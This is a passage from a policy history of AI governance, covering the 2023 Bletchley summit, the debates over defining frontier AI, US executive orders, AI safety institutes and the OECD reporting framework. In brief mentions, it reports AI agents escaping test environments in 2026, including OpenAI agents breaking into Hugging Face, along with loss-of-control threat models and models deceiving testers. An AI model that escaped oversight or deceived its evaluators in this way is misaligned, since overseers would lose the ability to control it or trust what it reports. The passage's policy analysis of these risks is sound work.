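The OECD launched the revised framework on 28 May 2026, with simpler questions, more tick-boxes and new questions on AI agents. It also invited more kinds of organisation to take part, including small firms and companies that only use other people's models. By the end of November the OECD had published 35 reports that year. Ten were from France, which held the G7 presidency and had produced none in 2025. No organisation in Britain or Italy had filed a report in either year, although Italy's presidency had asked for the framework.

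OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported again. Other participants included the Paris transport operator RATP and a South Korean preparatory school. Opening the framework to everyone makes sense if the goal is to spread careful habits through the economy, but it does much less about catastrophic risk, which depends on a handful of frontier developers. Two of those developers, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, are not on the OECD's list. More than 50 organisations pledged in May to file a report, according to OECD (2026), but fewer than half had done so six months later.

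The new questions on agents were timely. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September build or deploy agents, and that 20 of those 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight said that they assess the whole arrangement, including the tools an agent can use and the systems it can reach. This kind of assessment matters when an agent gets out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July. But an annual questionnaire is too slow to warn anyone of an incident. The public learned of that summer's escapes from the companies involved, independent researchers and government testers.

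Governments still support the process. By January 2026, 57 countries had joined a Friends Group that backs it, many more than had negotiated it. The OECD first set a deadline of 1 September 2026 for reports to be included in its next review, but will now include any that arrive by 15 January 2027, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. The French developer Mistral, which pledged in May to report but had not appeared on the list by the end of November, has a few weeks left to submit.

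## June to October 2023: Britain decides to host a summit and fixes its scope

Rishi Sunak could call a summit without anyone's agreement, whereas the G7 governments had to agree with one another on every line of the Hiroshima code. He announced one on 7 June 2023, eight days after the statement on extinction came out and just before he met President Biden at the White House. Officials mentioned the statement in their press release, writing that dozens of leading experts had warned AI might endanger humanity much as pandemics or nuclear weapons could. They gave no venue and no date more specific than "this autumn".

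### Why Britain wanted to host

The UK government gave several reasons for hosting the summit in the press release. Sunak had discussed AI with the other G7 leaders in Hiroshima and with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. DeepMind was based in King's Cross, and the other two companies had just opened offices in London. Officials ranked Britain third in the world in AI, behind the United States and China, and said that leaving the European Union let Britain act "more quickly and agilely".

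Brexit explains why Britain wanted to host a summit better than why it could, since EU members can host summits too, as France did in 2025. Britain no longer had a say in the EU's AI Act and needed another way to influence the rules. As Ritchie and colleagues point out, it lacked America's direct influence over the industry, the EU's power over a large market, and China's economic weight. Hosting talks suited Britain because it had many of the experts, though few of the companies. In 2018, the Lords committee that proposed a London summit had already warned that Britain must define a realistic role for itself or be "relegated to the role of a passive observer".

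Sunak also wanted economic growth, at a time when productivity was rising slowly and business investment had stalled. In the same press release, officials announced that the American data company Palantir would base its European AI work in Britain. Sunak later said that leading on safe AI would attract jobs and investment, so he evidently saw no conflict between safety and growth.

In Washington, Sunak was asked why a country as big as the United States would listen to a "mid-sized nation". "That mid-size country happens to be a global leader in AI," he replied, according to Verdict, adding that few Western countries apart from the United States had more expertise. The reply made a good case for Britain's expertise but didn't address the underlying doubt, which was about its power. Google owned DeepMind, and OpenAI and Anthropic were American. Britain could invite and advise these companies,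 but it had little legal power over them, as its officials found out that summer.

### The taskforce changes its purpose

Ministers had announced the £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce in April to build "sovereign capabilities" and encourage adoption. They modelled it on the taskforce that had bought COVID-19 vaccines, which brought in outside experts and moved quickly. They talked about safety from the start, but mostly as something that would help people trust and adopt the technology.

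In June Sunak put Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the call for a pause, in charge of the taskforce. Hogarth had written that year, "We are not powerless to slow down this race", and thought it "deeply wrong" that a few private companies could make decisions affecting every life on Earth without democratic oversight. Sunak probably did not choose him to speed up adoption. Under Hogarth the taskforce turned to testing models for dangers, and the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce.

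In October Sunak cited the £100 million as proof that Britain spent more on AI safety than any other country, though ministers had announced the same money six months earlier as spending on national capability.

Sunak kept the government's March plan to leave AI to existing regulators. In August, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a guide for British policymakers, pointed out that ministers worried about stifling investment at home while the prime minister talked about safety abroad. The guide attributes this mismatch to a lack of clarity about what the risks were. A simpler explanation may be that a taskforce that tests models by agreement requires no law, so Sunak could have one without giving up the March plan.

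### What "early or priority access" meant

On 12 June Sunak told a technology conference in London that the three companies had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". TIME reports that the government and the companies had negotiated this wording but none of the technical details, and that a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what it meant. Because the wording said "early or priority", a company could keep its word by giving Britain priority access to a model that was already on sale, which would be too late to prevent much harm.

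The government asked for the models' weights, the parameters that a developer sets during training. With the weights, British testers could have run the models on secure government computers, asked about nuclear secrets without a company seeing the questions, and studied the models' inner workings as well as their answers. They could also have fine-tuned the models, which the Alignment Research Center had not been able to do when it tested GPT-4.

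The companies refused to hand over their weights, which were their most valuable property and which they had spent millions of dollars protecting from hostile states. If they gave the weights to one government, others would ask for them too, including some that were not democratic. British officials then realised they could run the tests they had in mind through a chat interface, and dropped the request. Privately, they conceded it had been a mistake to ask. They had decided it was more important to stay on good terms with the companies, which could withdraw access altogether.

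If the tests ran on a company's own computers, its staff could still read the questions and adjust the model to pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type in anything classified. To find out whether a model could help with a dangerous virus, the testers would ask about a harmless one. Geoffrey Irving, later chief scientist of the AI Safety Institute that grew out of the taskforce, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice on the harmless virus could do the same for the dangerous one. That is plausible for general laboratory technique, but less so for facts specific to one pathogen.

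The promise did lead the institute to test at least three leading models before their launch by January 2025: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Irving acknowledged, however, that such tests could find dangers but not rule them out, and that some experiments were possible only inside the companies. He said he would ask for weights again, "more intensely", if the institute needed them.

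### How "frontier AI" became the subject

In June officials said the summit would consider "the risks of AI, including frontier systems". By October they were promising a deep discussion of "AI safety at the frontier" and had left other AI issues to other meetings.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the fullest case for treating these models separately. They defined frontier AI as very capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to threaten public safety. Their examples included letting a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control through deception. They did not think existing models had such capabilities yet.

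The word "could" in the definition matters because a rule that applied only to models known to be dangerous couldn't require the tests that would show whether a model is dangerous. The group therefore suggested that regulators begin with models that advance the state of the art, perhaps those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was probably more than any developer had yet used.

Britain planned to regulate AI where people used it, for example in hospitals or banks. Anderljung and colleagues argued that this would not be enough for frontier models. Developers cannot predict which dangerous abilities a model will have, and users keep finding ways round the safeguards. Models also spread beyond their intended users. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. A team at Stanford then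 spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. Hospital and bank regulators have no authority over a dangerous model once a criminal has it. The group wanted safety standards, a duty to report to regulators, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences.

Officials had already written of "frontier AI labs" in the June press release, so the paper did not introduce the term to the government. But it made an argument for the term, and others seem to have adopted some of its language. Anderljung and colleagues wrote of severe risks to "public safety and global security", and by October the taskforce was concentrating on systems that posed significant risks to the same two things. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft named their new industry body the Frontier Model Forum. Ritchie and colleagues conclude that the idea "proved useful enough to gain currency", but their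 assessment is not independent, because Anderljung is one of them.

The government's definition for the summit covered general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models" and did not mention danger. A government could therefore accept it without believing that any model was a threat, which is convenient for a host that wants many signatures. The definition is also unstable, because the most advanced models keep changing. Officials misapplied it themselves in one October paper, writing that future systems would need better memory, planning and autonomy to "fully meet the definition", although they had based the definition on models that already existed.

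Both definitions exclude narrow systems, such as a program that only designs toxic molecules. Anderljung and colleagues reasoned that someone who builds such a system on purpose is easier to hold liable under ordinary law. British diplomats were less sure about excluding them, and by mid-October they had added "specific narrow AI" with dangerous abilities to their draft of the summit's declaration.

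### Critics of the category

Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was not precise enough for a law. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher whom they thanked for feedback, had a more basic objection. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, whether a pen or an AI model, will never do harm. He concluded that a regulator who insists on safe models will end up letting the public use them only through a restricted service like ChatGPT, while the companies keep the full version. If AI becomes as powerful as worried people expect, he argued, those few companies will have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to supervise them, and others will try to steal the models or spend about $100 million to train their own.

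Howard also pointed out that many of the paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google. Seven of the 24 listed a post at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, including three of the six lead authors. The paper carries a notice that not every author endorsed every claim.

Howard proposed regulating uses and leaving development alone, arguing that a model is only a mathematical function and does nothing until somebody connects it to something. This is the weaker part of his case. He expected thieves to go after unreleased models, and a stolen model can do harm that its developer never allowed. Testing can also do harm. OpenAI's agents were being tested, not working for a customer, when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Howard could answer that giving an agent tools already counts as use, but then a regulator of uses would have to oversee work inside the laboratory, which is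 roughly what Anderljung and colleagues wanted.

His point about power is harder to answer. Anderljung and colleagues called open release "an important public good" and wanted to restrict it only for the most dangerous models. But they had no real plan for limiting what a licensed company might do with an advantage the state had helped it keep.

Others disliked the word "frontier" itself. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) recalls that Americans used talk of frontiers to excuse land grabs and exploitation, and warns that the metaphor could do the same for AI. Helfrich's *The harms of terminology* (2024) calls for rejecting the term altogether. The metaphor does flatter the companies by casting them as pioneers, but it is less clear that another name would have changed the summit's agenda.

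### The October papers

On 25 October, a week before the summit, the government published its analysis of the risks, which officials stressed was not government policy. The main document, *Frontier AI*, first covers societal harms, including unreliable information, lost jobs and bias, then misuse, including deliberate disinformation, and finally loss of control. The reviewers, who disagreed about a lot, included Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, one of the two computer scientists who wrote AI Snake Oil, which had called the pause letter misleading.

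Officials described two ways people could lose control of AI. People might hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or better at making them, until taking control back becomes too difficult. An AI system might also reduce human control itself. To do so, it would need the ability to overcome countermeasures and a disposition to reduce control, either because someone had told it to or because training had given it a goal nobody intended. Officials saw early signs of relevant abilities, such as lying consistently in simple games, but not enough to pose a significant risk. They called such a catastrophe "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

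They also wrote that the "overarching risk" was a loss of trust that would deny people the benefits of AI. Ranking this above biological weapons was odd, and suggests that the pro-innovation policy of March still guided their thinking.

Officials at the UK Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for the annex *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). They wrote that they could not rule out an existential threat, but immediately added that many experts thought this highly unlikely, because AI systems would have to outpace people's defences, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. They did not say how many experts held each view. City AM's *No10* said in its headline that Downing Street could not rule out an existential threat to humanity, though it also reported the doubts.

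Officials noted in the annex that many of the experts who expected artificial general intelligence soon had a commercial interest in it, and that companies' need for investment was "highly likely" to influence what they said in public and in private. The experts' estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 2025 to never. Officials wrote five scenarios for 2030 rather than choose among these estimates. In one, open-source developers combine existing tools into agents that hijack computers to reach their goals, and terrorists try to use the agents to make biological weapons. In another, the technology works much as its operators intend but causes unemployment and poverty.

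Sunak presented the papers the next day at the Royal Society. He said that humanity might lose control of AI "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", but that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet.

### Present harms and absent people

Many critics thought Sunak was worrying about the wrong things. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reports on a panel at the Royal Society the day before his speech. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which releases its image models openly, complained of a focus on "a small basket of speculative risks" at the expense of everyday ones. Gina Neff of Cambridge was more concerned that a few firms might come to dictate the terms of the economy, and said questions about such power "aren't on the table at the summit". Other speakers raised the rights of the workers who label training data.

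Andrew Pakes of the trade union Prospect made a related complaint, that the organisers had left out workers and unions although employers were already using AI to recruit and discipline staff. In August, Janjeva and colleagues, including Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin, had advised the government to learn from people AI had already harmed. Whittlestone and Avin had also helped write the July paper on frontier AI, so at least some supporters of special rules for frontier models cared about existing harms too.

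The organisers replied in *AI Safety Summit*, the UK government's summary of the preparations, that they had engaged with hundreds of people, businesses and civil society organisations at events and with many more online. Sunak promised that his new safety institute would examine everything from bias to the most extreme risks. In the annex, officials called reducing present risks very important and said they had not covered them in detail because good publications already did. These replies answer the charge of indifference better than the charge of exclusion, because Pakes wanted a place at the summit itself, and a place at an earlier event was a lesser substitute.

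The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) have since tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, presenting the risks of AI in different ways to see how this affected what people worried about. Participants who read dramatic warnings remained just as alert to present problems, and participants overall were more concerned about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about extinction. Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, according to the University of Zurich.

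The experiments are good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction makes the public forget about bias, but much weaker evidence about governments. A survey respondent can worry about both problems at once, while ministers and summits have limited time. Critics such as Deborah Raji had complained about how lawmakers' time was spent, which the experiments did not measure. The experiments also tested a single exposure to a warning, which can't show the effect of months of headlines. Governments were still dealing with present harms elsewhere that autumn, in the EU's negotiations over the AI Act and in the G7's code. The summit gave less time to those harms than the critics wanted, but nobody has shown that it led governments as a whole to do less about them.

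Other critics of Sunak agreed with the focus on extinction but thought the remedies too weak. In *Taking control* (2025), first written for the summit, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI objects to letting companies test their own models and decide for themselves when to stop. In aviation or nuclear power, a company must show that its product is safe, whereas under such a policy someone else has to show that the model is dangerous. Miotti wanted governments to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations outside a single international laboratory, which no government came close to proposing. That limit is a hundredth of the level at which Anderljung and colleagues would have started to pay special attention.

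By then the British had drafted a declaration. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) describes a version dated 16 October, in which the British warned of "significant, even catastrophic, harm" and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They traced the worst risks to deliberate misuse and to AI systems that "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The European Commission wanted the text to fit its own legislation. The British hoped to settle the wording by 25 October, which left very little time to persuade a country that had not helped to shape the project.

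### Inviting China

In June Sunak spoke of working with "likeminded allies" and of an "open, democratic international system", wording that does not suggest he planned to invite China. Matt Clifford told MPs that the organisers decided early to include China, which may still be right if they decided soon after the announcement.

Members of Sunak's own party who wanted a harder line on China opposed the invitation. They had reason to be wary, since China was a rival in AI and the United States was trying to keep advanced chips away from it. Ritchie and colleagues write that Sunak's team thought an agreement would mean far less without China, and was not sure that China would accept. In his October speech, Sunak argued that no serious strategy for AI could leave out the leading AI powers. This is hard to dispute for catastrophic risk, because a model built in China could be as dangerous as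 one built elsewhere.

The narrow scope probably made it easier to invite China. British and Chinese officials could both say that terrorists should not get help with biological weapons. They would have found it much harder to agree on surveillance or free expression, which some of the summit's critics wanted to discuss.

On 18 October, while the British text was still a draft, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Like the British draft, it called for human control of AI, testing based on levels of risk, and action against misuse by terrorists. But the Chinese government wanted the United Nations to lead, developing countries to have a larger say, and possibly a new international institution. It also opposed exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold back other countries' AI,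 an obvious reference to the American chip controls, which the United States had tightened the day before.

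## October and November 2023: the United States and Britain compete to lead

Like China, the United States and Britain had their own plans that autumn. Between 26 October and 2 November 2023, each founded an AI safety institute. President Biden also required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models, which Prime Minister Sunak did not want to do in Britain.

### Eight days

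Sunak moved first, announcing at the Royal Society on Thursday 26 October that Britain would set up "the world's first AI Safety Institute". Sunak (2023) argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that so far only the developers had been testing their models, and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. The same day, the White House announced that Vice President Harris would give a major speech on AI in London on 1 November, the day the summit was due to open (*Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen*, 2023).

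On Monday 30 October, as the G7 leaders welcomed their code for developers, Biden signed Executive Order 14110. At the signing, Harris said that what America did at home should serve as a model for other countries, and that America could build global consensus on AI "in a way that no other country can" (Biden and Harris, *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris*). A Financial Times column on Today in the Markets praised her honesty but not her diplomacy.

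On Wednesday, with the summit under way at Bletchley Park, Harris spoke to about 250 guests at the US embassy in London. She announced the United States AI Safety Institute, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told the summit about it the same day. Harris met Sunak in Downing Street that evening and went to Bletchley on Thursday.

The British government formally launched its institute that Thursday, 2 November, as the summit ended. Britain had announced its institute six days before the Americans announced theirs, but opened it a day after they did. It still had the better claim to be first, because its institute already had researchers at work, while the American one was only a plan. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the British institute as the Frontier AI Taskforce made permanent, with Ian Hogarth still as chair.

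### From promises to a duty to report

The Biden administration had started with voluntary commitments, which seven companies made in July 2023 and eight more made in September. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, report weaknesses they found, protect the models from theft, and develop ways for people to recognise AI-generated sound and images. No court could enforce these promises. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, called the commitments a "minimum" baseline and an initial step, saying that without regulation some technology companies put profit before their customers' wellbeing and the public's safety.

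Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) runs to 36 pages and covers fraud, discrimination, jobs, competition and privacy as well as security. Only a few paragraphs set rules for frontier AI. They apply to any "dual-use foundation model", which Biden defined as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. For example, a model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to build biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically find and exploit software flaws in a wide range of targets, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". A model that meets this definition is still covered if its developer adds safeguards.

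All three examples appear in the paper on frontier AI that Anderljung and colleagues published in July. They had also suggested 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for regulators, and Biden's order used the same number. The order's drafters had very likely read the paper.

Companies that were developing such models, or intended to, had to tell the Department of Commerce:

- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
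- who owned and held the models' weights, and how securely
- how the models performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make them safer.

The tests were to follow guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, had not yet written. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. This made reporting the results of self-replication tests a legal duty for American companies, though a company that had run no tests in these areas had nothing to report.

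Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence and demand information from it. He justified this as a way to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The argument is a little strained, since Congress wrote the act to secure supplies and there was no shortage of AI. But Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and using the act meant Biden did not have to wait for one. However, the next president could revoke the order without Congress. Harris said in London that she and Biden also wanted legislation.

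The reporting rules were to take effect within 90 days. Commerce could set its own technical conditions for which models the rules covered, and until it did, the threshold was 10²⁶ operations of training compute. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, that takes about 29,000 chips running for 100 days, which only a handful of companies could afford in 2023. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, so Biden's officials evidently did not think a model's danger depends on compute alone. About 29 chips would reach the lower threshold in 100 days, which a small start-up could afford.

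Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second in one data centre. The 29,000 chips needed to reach 10²⁶ operations, each with a maximum of about 10¹⁵ a second, would total 2.9 × 10¹⁹ a second, less than a third of that threshold. A company could therefore train a model large enough to report on a cluster too small to report. The government would then have no separate report on the cluster against which to check the company's report of the training.

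Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreigners who rented their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The government could have learned something from these reports about training by foreign companies, but only those that used American providers.

Biden did not require a licence, so a company that had reported alarming test results could still release the model. But the duty to report partly answered a question Sunak had asked on 26 October about how governments could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. A government can demand a model's test results before it understands the model, and then use them to understand it better.

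### "Existential" for whom?

In her London speech, Harris accepted that AI might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons on a scale that could "endanger the very existence of humanity". She then described people whom AI was already harming: an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father imprisoned because of biased face recognition. She asked whether each harm was not "existential" for that person or the family. She wanted "AI safety" to cover everything from threats to humanity to threats to individuals.

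In a background note to reporters in Bilbassy-Charters (2023), *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*, a White House official wrote that many people in the debate wanted governments to have an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats. The official said the vice president often asked in reply, "existential to whom?"

This is a reasonable point about priorities, since the people she described exist and the victims of a future bioweapon may never exist. It is less helpful as a definition. A wrongful conviction can ruin a life, but a court can overturn it and a city can stop using the software. Philosophers wanted a separate word for extinction because nobody can correct anything afterwards. The remedies also differ, since a right of appeal would help the man without a health plan but do nothing about a pandemic.

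Both threats to humanity that Harris named were forms of misuse. She did not mention AI escaping human control, although Biden had included it in his executive order two days earlier and Sunak had mentioned it at the Royal Society.

Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told ITPro Today that Sunak chose his subject to avoid duplicating work that the G7 and others were already doing on the rest. That explanation fits what the G7 was doing that week, though critics suspected that Sunak also wanted to please technology companies. Dragoș Tudorache, who helped to lead work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, said it made no sense to see a substantial risk "and then you do nothing about it".

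That criticism was harsh, since the British government was building a testing team, but it pointed to something odd about that week. Sunak talked about extinction more than any other leader yet required the least of companies by law, while Biden, who had said nothing about extinction in public, created a legal duty that covered biological weapons, self-replication and deception.

The two institutes' plans were also more alike than the speeches. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four subjects for British testing: help with weapons and crime, effects on society (including bias, privacy and psychological harm), the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) said the American institute would evaluate "dangerous capabilities" and also write guidance on discrimination and watermarks.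 Both plans fit Harris's definition of AI safety.

### Rivals or partners

The United States and Britain appeared to be competing. In the same background note, the White House official wrote that Harris would "re-assert US global leadership on AI". She spoke away from the summit to get more press attention, according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). Some of Sunak's guests also left Bletchley early to meet her. A source in Britain's technology department said it was "not necessarily a bad thing" that the Americans had timed a "policy blitz" for the summit, but that "we would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early" (DW, *AI summit in UK seeks global consensus on mitigating risk*, 2023). Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, called the timing insensitive and said that the United States "definitely cut across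 the summit".

Bloomberg also quoted Raimondo telling the summit that "we will compete as nations", though she probably was not referring mainly to Britain. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) quotes her as saying that countries "can and must search for global solutions" even as they compete. She said this on the same stage as a Chinese vice-minister.

The officials denied any rivalry, though politicians say such things about allies whatever they think. Sunak told a Politico podcast that he thought "actually the opposite" and was pleased that the Americans had used his summit for the speech and the order, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2024). He had told Harris in front of reporters that her speech was "incredibly significant". Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris in Press Gaggle*, praised his "great leadership" in return.

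According to a British official who spoke to Bloomberg, the Americans had told Britain about their institute months earlier and had planned to announce it during the summit. If so, Sunak knew when he promised the "world's first" institute that a second was coming within a week. The official had an obvious reason to play down any friction. But by 2 November, when Raimondo said the institutes would work "in lockstep", the two governments had a joint plan that would have been hard to improvise overnight.

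In April 2024 the United States and Britain signed an agreement for their AI safety institutes to develop tests together. The institutes later jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude and found it better than any other model they had tried at software tasks that might speed up AI research. TIME reported that testers could also "routinely" get round its safeguards.

The two governments seem to have cooperated on the work while competing for the credit. The competition was uneven. Sunak needed the summit to show that Britain mattered, but Harris could draw attention away from it with a fifteen-minute speech. British AI companies attracted $4.4 billion of investment in 2022, less than a tenth of the American total, according to Stanford University figures that Bloomberg cited.

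Harris's office also helped people from civil society get invitations to the summit after complaints that the guest list favoured industry, ITPro Today reported. They included Deborah Raji, who had criticised the focus on extinction; Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office; and Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology.

### What the two institutes could do

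The British government told its institute to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute was to test models before and after release, do basic safety research, and share what it learned with other governments. It was not a regulator, and officials wrote that it would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for a decision to release one. Its access to models depended on the promises that Sunak had obtained in the spring.

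The American institute had no power to stop a release either. It started with less money, and its staff worked in mouldy offices in Maryland and Colorado. Britain gave its institute the taskforce's £100 million and promised to continue the 2024–25 level of funding every year until 2030, if the institute still needed it. TIME put the British funding at about ten times the American budget. The British institute also hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

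By January 2025 the British institute had tested 16 models. Two people told TIME that it had found no significant unknown risks in Google's Gemini Ultra before the launch. The institute often did not disclose its results or whether a company had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Those are fair reasons to withhold the details of a biological test, but it is harder to see why the institute could not say whether a company had fixed a fault.

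The American institute did not sign early-access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic until August 2024, more than a year after Sunak's deal. But it had two advantages that Britain could not buy. The companies were American, so Washington could make laws for them and London mostly could not. And in October 2024 Biden asked the institute to work on classified tests with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, whereas British testers, who worked on the companies' own computers, had agreed not to enter secret information.

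The institute also belonged to the department that received the companies' reports under Biden's order. It could not require a developer to hand over a model for testing, but the US government had a legal right to the developer's own test results. The British government had no such right. The Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising "binding regulation" of the few companies that build the most powerful models, but by January 2025 it had not put such a bill before Parliament.

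### The order goes and the names change

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. Later that month he told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under it, according to the Federal Register (2025). The order's weak legal basis had mattered as much as one might have feared. Trump did not close the American institute, but in February its supporters were worried about large layoffs. Givens, who had been to Bletchley, told Fortune (2025) that eliminating it "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive".

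Both governments then dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons and crime, not on bias or free speech. This focus kept the weapons and cyberattacks at the upper end of Harris's full spectrum but left out the harms at the lower end. In June the Department of Commerce renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center was to be industry's main government contact for testing and to look for weaknesses in both American and foreign systems (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

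The Trump administration resumed testing in 2026. In May the center signed agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI before release. It had already renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails.

Trump signed his own order on frontier models on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, but the method is very different. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the NSA uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days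 before they share the model with other trusted partners. Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or clearance.

Trump's threshold is better than Biden's in one way: it measures what a model can do, so it won't go out of date when developers learn to get the same ability from less compute. But it measures only cyber abilities, so it would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking and excellent at designing pathogens, and it might miss one that deceived its testers. Because the test is secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly. Developers submit their models voluntarily, so the framework works least well for a company with something to hide. The White House finished the details in August but had not published them when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

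In June officials also told the center to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the new order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center had not resumed them by early November, when ABC News published an Associated Press investigation, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The director it hired in April was gone within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also runs the center. Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political advisers will soften findings the industry dislikes. Others think closer ties to the president might bring the center more money.

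By then it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and that the government has adopted the term, though some experts find it more aspirational than accurate. Sunak used the term at the Royal Society in 2023 to mean the kind of AI that people might lose control of.

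In January 2025 TIME suggested that the British institute's main attraction might be its stability, and its funding, at least, has been stable. The American center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. But most of the leading companies are still American. In September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from their test environments, Trump asked those companies for "tremendous self-policing". His administration has not said how it will check whether they do it.

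## November 2023: what was agreed at Bletchley Park

On 1 November 2023, ministers and officials from 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park and published a joint declaration on frontier AI. The next day they commissioned a scientific report, and a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to cooperate on testing new models. None of these agreements was legally binding.

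### What the declaration commits anyone to

The Bletchley Declaration begins with AI's benefits and then turns to its present harms. It lists human rights, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and several other concerns, and affirms the "necessity and urgency of addressing them". But it sets out no steps of its own to address them and only welcomes work under way elsewhere. The plan of work near the end covers only "addressing frontier AI risk".

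The signatories defined the frontier much as the British had, by comparison with "today's most advanced models". If "today" means whenever the definition is applied, a model stops counting as frontier once better ones appear, even though it is as useful to a terrorist as before. Nobody has had to settle what "today" means, because the declaration contains nothing to enforce.

The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about disinformation, which they thought frontier AI might amplify. They wrote that there was "potential" for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but gave no probability or date and did not claim that any existing model could cause it. A government that thought a catastrophe very unlikely could therefore sign. The declaration does not use the words "extinction", "existential" or "superintelligence".

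In their draft of 16 October, the British had warned of AI systems that "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The final text referred instead to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase broad enough to cover a chatbot that misunderstands an instruction. The phrase about catastrophic harm hardly changed. The negotiators apparently found it easier to agree on how bad the harm might be than on whether a machine might seek power. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a week later that they had needed to keep the declaration "relatively high-level".

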